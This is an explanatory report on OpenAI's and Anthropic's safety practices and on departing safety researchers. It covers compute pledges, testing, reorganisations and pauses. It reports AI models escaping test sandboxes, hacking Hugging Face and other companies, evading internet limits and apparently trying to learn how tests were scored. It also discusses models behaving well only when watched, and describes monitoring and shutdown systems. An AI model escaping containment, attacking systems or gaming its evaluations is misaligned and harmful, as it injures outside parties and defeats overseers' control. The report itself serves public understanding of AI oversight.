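In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to find ways to control superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. They also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. This work would need a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

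The pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people understood it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. It also didn't specify how to spread the 20% over four years. Suppose the chips secured by then could do 100 units of work a year. The pledge could mean 20 units for alignment research every year, or 20 units over the whole four years, an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI's chips were doing 500 units a year by 2025, those yearly amounts would be 4% and 1% of the company's computing.

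OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on superintelligence alignment, without saying how much of it the team itself would receive. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

The Superalignment team received nowhere near 20% even of the July 2023 total, according to about six anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Managers reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. One source said nobody had ever given the team a clear method for calculating the 20%.

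The sources disagreed about when Leike's team began to run short of computing power. Five supported his public complaint that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and said its access got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after that, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the attempt to remove Altman can't be the main cause, and ordinary competition for scarce chips is more likely.

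Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares, and so many people rarely agree on a point like this. But Fortune, which published the article, gave no budget figures. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which doesn't explain how the magazine arrived at the number. If OpenAI's total compute had more than doubled by early 2024, a 2% share would not be far below the less generous reading of the pledge.

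OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike in public, writing that safety work must "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to control much more powerful ones. That strategy is defensible because theories about future systems may turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI had promised the computing power specifically for work on superintelligence, so a change of strategy doesn't rebut the complaint that it broke the promise.

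OpenAI could still claim by July 2027, when the four years end, that its alignment work as a whole had used the promised amount of compute. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the announcement did not say how much compute the company had secured.

By August 2026, OpenAI was spending heavily on a different kind of safety work, using other AI systems to monitor its most capable models for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Monitoring doesn't fulfil the 2023 pledge, because it protects current models and is not research into superintelligence. But it is much harder to cut, because OpenAI now requires it before staff can train or test its stronger models with tools. The Superalignment team had to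 ask for chips that product teams also wanted, and when managers refused, other work could continue.

### Time for testing

In 2024, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the final safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. OpenAI describes a much longer process in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It says more than 100 outside testers, who tried to make the model misbehave, had access to successive versions for several months before the launch.

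Both accounts can be true. Red-teamers may spend months on early versions while the people who check the finished model get only days. Testing early versions is useful, but it can miss problems that later training introduces.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who used to have months to examine a new model now had only days. That month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published rules on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. The new version says that OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment".

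Under this framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. If the scores stay below levels it set beforehand, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, can decide that no more testing is necessary. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. Smaller models derived from one that has already passed usually need no further safety measures.

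A lab can therefore shorten testing greatly without skipping a required step. Automated tests may take only a few days, and running them on every model could be more reliable than occasional manual studies. But a laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen can take months, and OpenAI can finish the required steps without one. The less time OpenAI has before launch, the more it relies on automated tests being good substitutes for such trials.

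Less is known about testing times for the 2026 models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) covers a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff about faster training and shorter release cycles. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It tested GPT-6 Astra for at least 25 days. After some initial testing, it reported on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities, then ran more tests until 1 September before confirming this.

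OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its models without the deadline of a launch. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence that models have learned to work secretly against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI would notice if they had.

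In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of this because OpenAI decides what access each assessment needs. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Still, evaluators should learn more from four months inside the company than from a few days with a finished model.

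### The safety teams OpenAI closed or merged

| Date | Team | Its work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling superintelligence | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned about 25 people |
| 2024 | AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the wider world for AGI | OpenAI closed it |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Keeping AI development in line with the company's values | OpenAI closed it |
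| July 2026 | All safety teams | Alignment, safeguards and testing | They now report to a vice-president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded the team |

Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would fold the Superalignment team into its broader research. ETV Bharat's Hindi edition reports that OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety into research and put every safety team under Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

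The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and given the team's work on biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin points out that the two accounts of who does the work largely match, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. ETV Bharat adds that the team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the safety of self-improving AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone below Jain is responsible for looking at all the catastrophic risks together.

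Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, repeats the Financial Times's account that OpenAI was streamlining the company before its stock-market listing. If that was the reason for the reported disbanding, it would be unusually direct evidence that preparing for public investors changed how a lab organised its safety work. But OpenAI was also reorganising many other parts of the company, so the change to the safety team may just have been part of that wider reorganisation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and the head of the applications business among those who had left or stepped back.

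### Whether integration helps or hurts

Chen defended the merger by saying it would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. An earlier role makes technical sense because developers shape much of a model's behaviour during training, by choosing what to reward. A separate team that first sees a nearly finished model can add filters or recommend a delay, but it can't easily change what the model has learned. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, which requires safety researchers to work closely with the people running the training.

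The argument against integration is that safety staff who report to a research leader may find it harder to oppose a launch, even if they gain influence over hundreds of small decisions. The leader's main job is to produce better models, and safety staff need the leader's approval to be promoted, get chips or warn senior management. A separate head of safety can take a disagreement to the chief executive without first persuading the person whose model would be delayed.

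OpenAI's experience gives only limited support to either side. The Superalignment team was separate and was led by a co-founder, yet managers refused its requests for chips. Being separate didn't help it much without a guaranteed budget. Neither form of organisation gives safety staff a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

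A lab could put the people who build safeguards inside research teams but keep the people who judge those safeguards separate. Banks similarly employ risk managers on trading desks and auditors who report to the board. OpenAI's outside evaluators and its safety committee might judge its safeguards, but the evaluators are there for a trial period and the committee's members are part-time. The July merger put staff who build safeguards and staff who judge them under the same research executive, so the critics' concern about independence is justified even if integration makes the models safer.

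### Rules that depend on what rivals do

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several labs' safety frameworks commit them to stopping development if a dangerous ability appears before safeguards are ready. A lab that keeps such a promise may fall behind competitors that never made one. Some frameworks therefore let the lab relax its rules in response to what competitors do.

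OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a type of dangerous ability if another developer releases a model that has that ability but lacks comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that will explain to anyone how to make a known pathogen. Terrorists could use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to answer the same questions would protect fewer people while still annoying legitimate biologists. In a case like this, it can be reasonable to relax the rule.

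The least careful lab could set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI needs only to be somewhat safer than that lab, so it could still be much less safe than its original rule required. Each new release may also add only a little to the existing risk, so several labs could relax their rules one after another while each honestly reports a small effect. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a "race to the bottom". The condition should slow such a race, but OpenAI judges the overall risk itself.

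Anthropic went further when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. As with OpenAI, the reasoning is that a pause by one careful lab might only hand the lead to a careless one. But several labs are often within months of each other. If each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none may pause, even if all would prefer a general slowdown.

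OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of any model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. One such ability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It slowed development and paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements, but did not stop everything, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of tasks remained paused.

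OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, since it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September and had specified new controls by then. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still planning the rewrite. OpenAI was therefore working out important safeguards after it had built the model that needed them.

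### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

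More time for testing would not necessarily have prevented this, because the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI had not isolated the agents securely enough. It had focused its monitoring on models its own staff were using and on its largest training runs, because it thought those were the most dangerous. It acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every task in which a model used tools. That gap may help explain why Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

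OpenAI says it misjudged where the risk lay, and there is no public evidence that anyone left out the monitoring to save money. Commercial pressure could still have played a part, as California alleges in its lawsuit. Monitoring every test would have used computing power that researchers wanted, and a company in less of a hurry might have been more willing to set it aside for monitoring.

Other labs had similar failures:

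- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations.
- Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a contractor's faulty test setup gave it internet access.
- Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It did so after The Wall Street Journal asked about the attacks.

These labs have such different legal forms that OpenAI's conversion can't be the main explanation for this kind of failure. The main explanation might be commercial competition, or it might be that the labs all underestimated how well the new models could hack.

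### The pauses, and what prompted them

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed valuable work in 2026, which is the best evidence against the claim that products always come first.

| Lab | What it held back | What had just happened | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack, and Astra's possible Critical rating | Until 28 August |
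| OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model in training contacted an outside chatbot | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Training of its latest model | Months of incidents at several labs | At least six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding the results they want. It is an important source of new abilities, and also of misbehaviour, because a model may find ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

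OpenAI's August pause was largely a reaction to public failure. The company admitted that the attack and Astra's abilities had made the work more urgent, and it was fixing weaknesses the attack had exposed. A lab that had put safety first from the start would have looked for those weaknesses sooner.

The September pause is better evidence of caution. A research model used a configuration error to reach a chatbot outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own monitoring caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, whereas in July Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. The September incident did far less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI still paused training and disconnected the models from the internet before resuming. It has since introduced a central system that can stop any model in its research network within 35 seconds. If that system fails, frontier research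 stops until it works again.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety can take priority over a product. The model had not harmed anyone outside the company, and OpenAI was under pressure to increase its revenue. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, so internal safety objections could still stop a launch after the July merger. But the delay came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another accident would have been extremely damaging, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decision.

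The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing it. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some newer, unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company has committed to a general halt.

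Anthropic announced its delay soon after its stock-market listing, when bad news could have cost its new shareholders billions of dollars. The delay shows that a lab can slow down even when its rules don't require it, since Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February. Dario Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A six-week delay was also easier for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI.

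These delays show that both labs will accept weeks of losses for safety, at least after a serious scare. There is no comparable example of either giving up its position among the leading labs. OpenAI seems to doubt that a company can do so alone. On 30 November it called for shared safety thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not suffer commercially, and said it had paused training in September despite the competitive disadvantage, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported. Shared limits would also serve OpenAI's business interests by protecting it from rivals that are catching up. But they would remove the excuse that a pause only helps someone less careful, making it easier to tell whether a lab was slow to act because of its competitors or its own priorities.

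## What departing safety researchers said

People who have worked at a lab can say more than outsiders about whether competition or the lab's own priorities made it slow to act on danger. Several said when they left that this had happened. Others made no such claim, though press accounts often group them with those who did.

The table sorts departures by what people said when they left. "Safety deprioritised" means the person said their employer put something else ahead of safety. "Commercial choice" covers objections to another business decision, such as advertising, and "industry's course" covers people who thought the leading labs as a group were on a dangerous path. Everyone else is listed under "no such reason", including people who wrote about danger without giving it as their reason for leaving. A dash means no new employer is known.

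| Person and role | Left | Stated reason | Next employer | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's seven founders, OpenAI staff | 2020–21 | Governance, and their own view of how to build AI | Anthropic | No such reason |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | AI Futures Project | Safety deprioritised |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief scientist | May 2024 | A new project that mattered to him personally | Safe Superintelligence | No such reason |
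| Jan Leike, OpenAI head of alignment | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Anthropic | Safety deprioritised |
| John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | August 2024 | More time for alignment and technical work | Anthropic | No such reason |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI policy adviser | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research | No such reason |
| Lilian Weng, OpenAI safety vice-president | November 2024 | Wanted to try something new | Thinking Machines Lab | No such reason |
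| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI safety researcher | Late 2024 | Changed culture; more useful outside | Eleos AI Research | No such reason |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | November 2024, announced in January 2025 | The race to AGI is too risky | Independent writing | Industry's course |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | — | Commercial choice |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | February 2026 | Nothing specific | None; planned to study poetry | No such reason |
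| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI head of safety systems | July 2026 | None known | — | No such reason |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic research infrastructure lead | About August 2026 | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better off | — | Safety deprioritised |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic pretraining researcher | September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | None; left the industry | Industry's course |
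| David Robinson, OpenAI safety transparency lead | Announced in October 2026 | OpenAI fixes dangers only after they appear | — | Safety deprioritised |

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and Zarkesh's team ran systems that other researchers used. Neither had a safety job, but both gave the danger of AI as their main reason for leaving.

### Anthropic's founders, 2020–21

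Scripps News reports that Anthropic's founders cited "governance concerns" for leaving OpenAI, which could mean almost anything from board seats to distrust of a particular manager. They left within about two years of Microsoft's first investment, so the money may have driven them out.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or because OpenAI was selling its technology, which he had helped it to do. He said that they disagreed about how to do such things, and that it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing against someone else's.

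Amodei's account serves his interests, because Anthropic now sells AI too and has taken money from Google and Amazon. But the founding of Anthropic supports it, since people who objected to outside capital in itself would be unlikely to have started another company that needed so much of it.

### Spring 2024

Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and had "reached a breaking point", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, despite the 20% pledge.

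Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'* reports that Leike called leaving OpenAI one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and did not object to building AGI. He soon joined Anthropic, which also depended on investors.

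Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. OpenAI described the end of the Superalignment team as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

His record during the attempt to remove Altman makes it harder to dismiss him as a bad loser. Transformer notes that he appears to have been one of the few employees who did not sign the letter demanding the directors' resignation. But he separately called on them to resign, so he was not an ally of the board that Altman had defeated.

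Sutskever led the same team and left the same week, but made no such charge. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. This seems inconsistent with the memo in which he had accused Altman of lying. He may have wanted to avoid a public fight, or he may have distrusted Altman but still thought well of OpenAI's research. The memo is evidence about Altman's conduct in 2023, but it isn't a statement of why Sutskever resigned.

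Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he gave up shares to be free to criticise it. This was a prediction, so OpenAI could not have disproved it at the time. It is a charge about safety because he expected OpenAI to fail when caution would matter most, but he said less than Leike about what managers were already doing.

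A departure alone is little evidence of why someone left. Transformer's list also includes Ryan Lowe, an alignment researcher who left in March, and Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who left in April to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. Transformer gives no reason for either departure. Both men worked on the dangers of AI and left during a bad period for OpenAI's safety staff, but O'Keefe also had a senior job to go to.

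### Late 2024 and early 2025

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that its leaders were committed to investing in it. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, but his statement directly contradicts the one Leike made three months earlier.

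Brundage advised OpenAI on how ready it and the rest of the world were for AGI. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely and be independent of any company. He also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't either. Press reports led with this warning. He did not present it as an accusation, and he thought OpenAI's own leaders would mostly agree with it.

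The next month, Weng said she felt ready for something new after almost seven years at OpenAI. She later helped found Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company.

Campbell is harder to classify. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was troubled by changes in the workplace culture since many important colleagues left, and thought she could do more from outside to protect people from the dangers of AI. Her trial testimony about the new directors is consistent with this account. A broader definition could group her with Leike, but saying that the culture has changed is a weaker claim than saying that managers chose products over safety.

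Adler's complaint was about all the labs. He announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier, and called the race to AGI a "risky gamble". He argued that no lab had solved alignment and that even one that wanted to go carefully would face competitors willing to cut corners. Fortune (2025) also reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the situation as a "race towards the edge of a cliff". On the day of Adler's announcement, though not in reply to him, Altman welcomed the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap new model had alarmed investors, and said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor.

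### Advertising and a letter about values

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with a guest essay in The New York Times whose title compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and she called the result an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argued that an advertising business built on that archive would give OpenAI a reason to influence its users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". It would also reward the company for keeping people engaged, which could make them more dependent on AI for support.

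OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected the company to stop keeping such pledges because of the "economic engine" it was building. She wrote that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment.

Her statement ties the complaint to OpenAI's need for money more closely than any other in the table, and it has little to do with loss of control. Researchers could test part of it by comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without advertisements, but they would find a slow drift towards holding people's attention much harder to detect.

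Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI without a public statement. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that before leaving, Cunningham accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's negative effects. Outsiders know about his complaint only because the message became public, so they can't assume that others who left quietly were content, or that they were protesting.

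Sharma left Anthropic in the same week as Hitzig's departure, and his exit drew far more attention than his letter justified. He had joined in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025. He worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In the letter, which had footnotes and ended with a poem, he wrote, "The world is in peril." Headlines left out the next sentence, in which he attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as to AI and bioweapons.

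He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he said that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He planned to return to Britain, study poetry and become "invisible" for a while. Perhaps he had seen Anthropic compromise on safety and chose not to describe it, but he did not name a decision that the company could defend or correct.

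PC Gamer also quotes a joke by Michal Podlewski, an X user, that the AI safety resignation letter is now a literary genre. His examples include Sutskever, Schulman, Leike and Kokotajlo.

### The head of safety who gave no reason

Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams. Stan reports that Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over safety systems from Weng in 2024. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, becoming the third person to hold the job in about two years.

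The timing suggests that the merger had something to do with Heidecke's departure, but he has not said why he left. He may have thought the new structure was unsafe, someone else may have got the bigger job, or the company may have wanted him to go. Even if he left over safety, his departure would count as a protest only if he had said that was the reason.

### Leaving over the race

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a thread that drew more than 125 million views. The statement resembles Leike's charge, but Coxon later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He worried that a company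 under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models.

His thread also suggests why people at the labs keep building AI if they think it could kill everyone. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon thought this was much too large a gamble for a private company. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs to slow down, but doubted that they would be enough to prevent a global race. He thought preventing one might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

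Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, speaking for himself, that Coxon was correct about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that AI has a better than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The company had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted.

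Hubinger and Coxon held similar views of the danger, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. A decision to resign therefore reflects both how dangerous someone thinks the work is and whether they expect to do more good inside or outside the lab. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon said at a Stanford event in November that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

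Zarkesh left Anthropic a few weeks before Coxon but did not publish his reasons until 26 November. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes reasoning that he thinks led well-meaning people astray. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises that keep it ahead become easier to justify. The argument also works only while the rivals look untrustworthy, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

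He traces how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also says that safety policies gave way to competitive pressure. One example is that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Another is that it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company keeps no record of a customer's exchanges.

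Zarkesh also makes much of the case for Anthropic. He thinks it selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He credits it with real sacrifices, including delaying its latest training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. His main objection is that Anthropic may have sped up the race and made cooperation harder, which is close to Coxon's view. The table lists him under "safety deprioritised" because he also says that particular safety policies gave way to competition.

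His letter is imperfect evidence of why he quit, because some of its reasoning may have come after the decision. He had some of these doubts before he resigned, but he acknowledges that he became much more convinced of his criticisms in the three months after he left, while talking to people at other labs and in AI safety.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He was in a good position to judge whether OpenAI had enough time between launches to examine a model properly. He was still recruiting an editor for his safety reports on 10 September, so he probably decided to leave at short notice.

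Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving its safeguards. He accepts that this worked for chatbots. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that agents which act in the world need far more rigour than even a few months earlier. He argues that the method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, because a lab that learns from its mistakes must keep making them. As models become more capable, each failure can do more damage, and a lab could not correct an irreversible loss of control in a later version.

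He gave two recent failures as evidence. The first was the Hugging Face attack in July. In the second, in September, a model in training got around its limits on internet access after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatised Chinese retelling of the essay.

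Robinson's alternative is for AI labs to plan slowly and carefully and to build in redundancy, as airports and nuclear power stations do. A tired aircraft mechanic may tick the wrong box, but other checks stop that mistake from causing a crash. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down.

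Redundancy would not be enough for the most capable systems. Labs test dangerous models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they are also training models that are good at escaping one. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has disclosed that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs. Once models are better at escaping than people are at containing them, safety depends on whether a model will do the right thing when nobody is watching. Current tests can't establish that, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

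Robinson therefore recommended that labs bring in safety experts from industries that already manage serious dangers, and that they develop the science needed to know how a model will behave unobserved before they build substantially more capable ones. He felt he should have stayed to fight for such changes, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He concluded that the pressure would have to come from outside, and told WBOI that governments could make redundancy an expectation.

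OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The second claim is true, since OpenAI had paused training in September and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the essay appeared. But the Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with the first claim, and Robinson could answer that a pause after a failure is an example of the method he was criticising.

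The best defence of iterative deployment is that real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, and that small releases give society time to adapt. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also learned through accidents, some of them terrible, which taught them what tends to break and which backups to add. Nobody has comparable knowledge of highly capable AI, so a lab could copy an airline's checklists and still check the wrong things. Robinson's second recommendation partly answers this objection, but he can't say how long the new science would take or what competitors would do in the meantime.

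His two examples also don't exactly match what he is criticizing. OpenAI had not deployed the models in either incident. One incident involved a group of models taking a test, and the other involved a model still in training. Earlier caution about public releases would not have prevented either failure, though better containment might have. The incidents are strong evidence for the more important part of his case, that OpenAI's research methods lacked redundancy. OpenAI has since introduced its central system for stopping research models, which directly answers his complaint about the September alarm.

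Outside evaluators could add some protection, but their access is narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. For now, the evaluators will miss much of what employees tell one another about safety, so departing staff remain an important source of information about a lab's culture.

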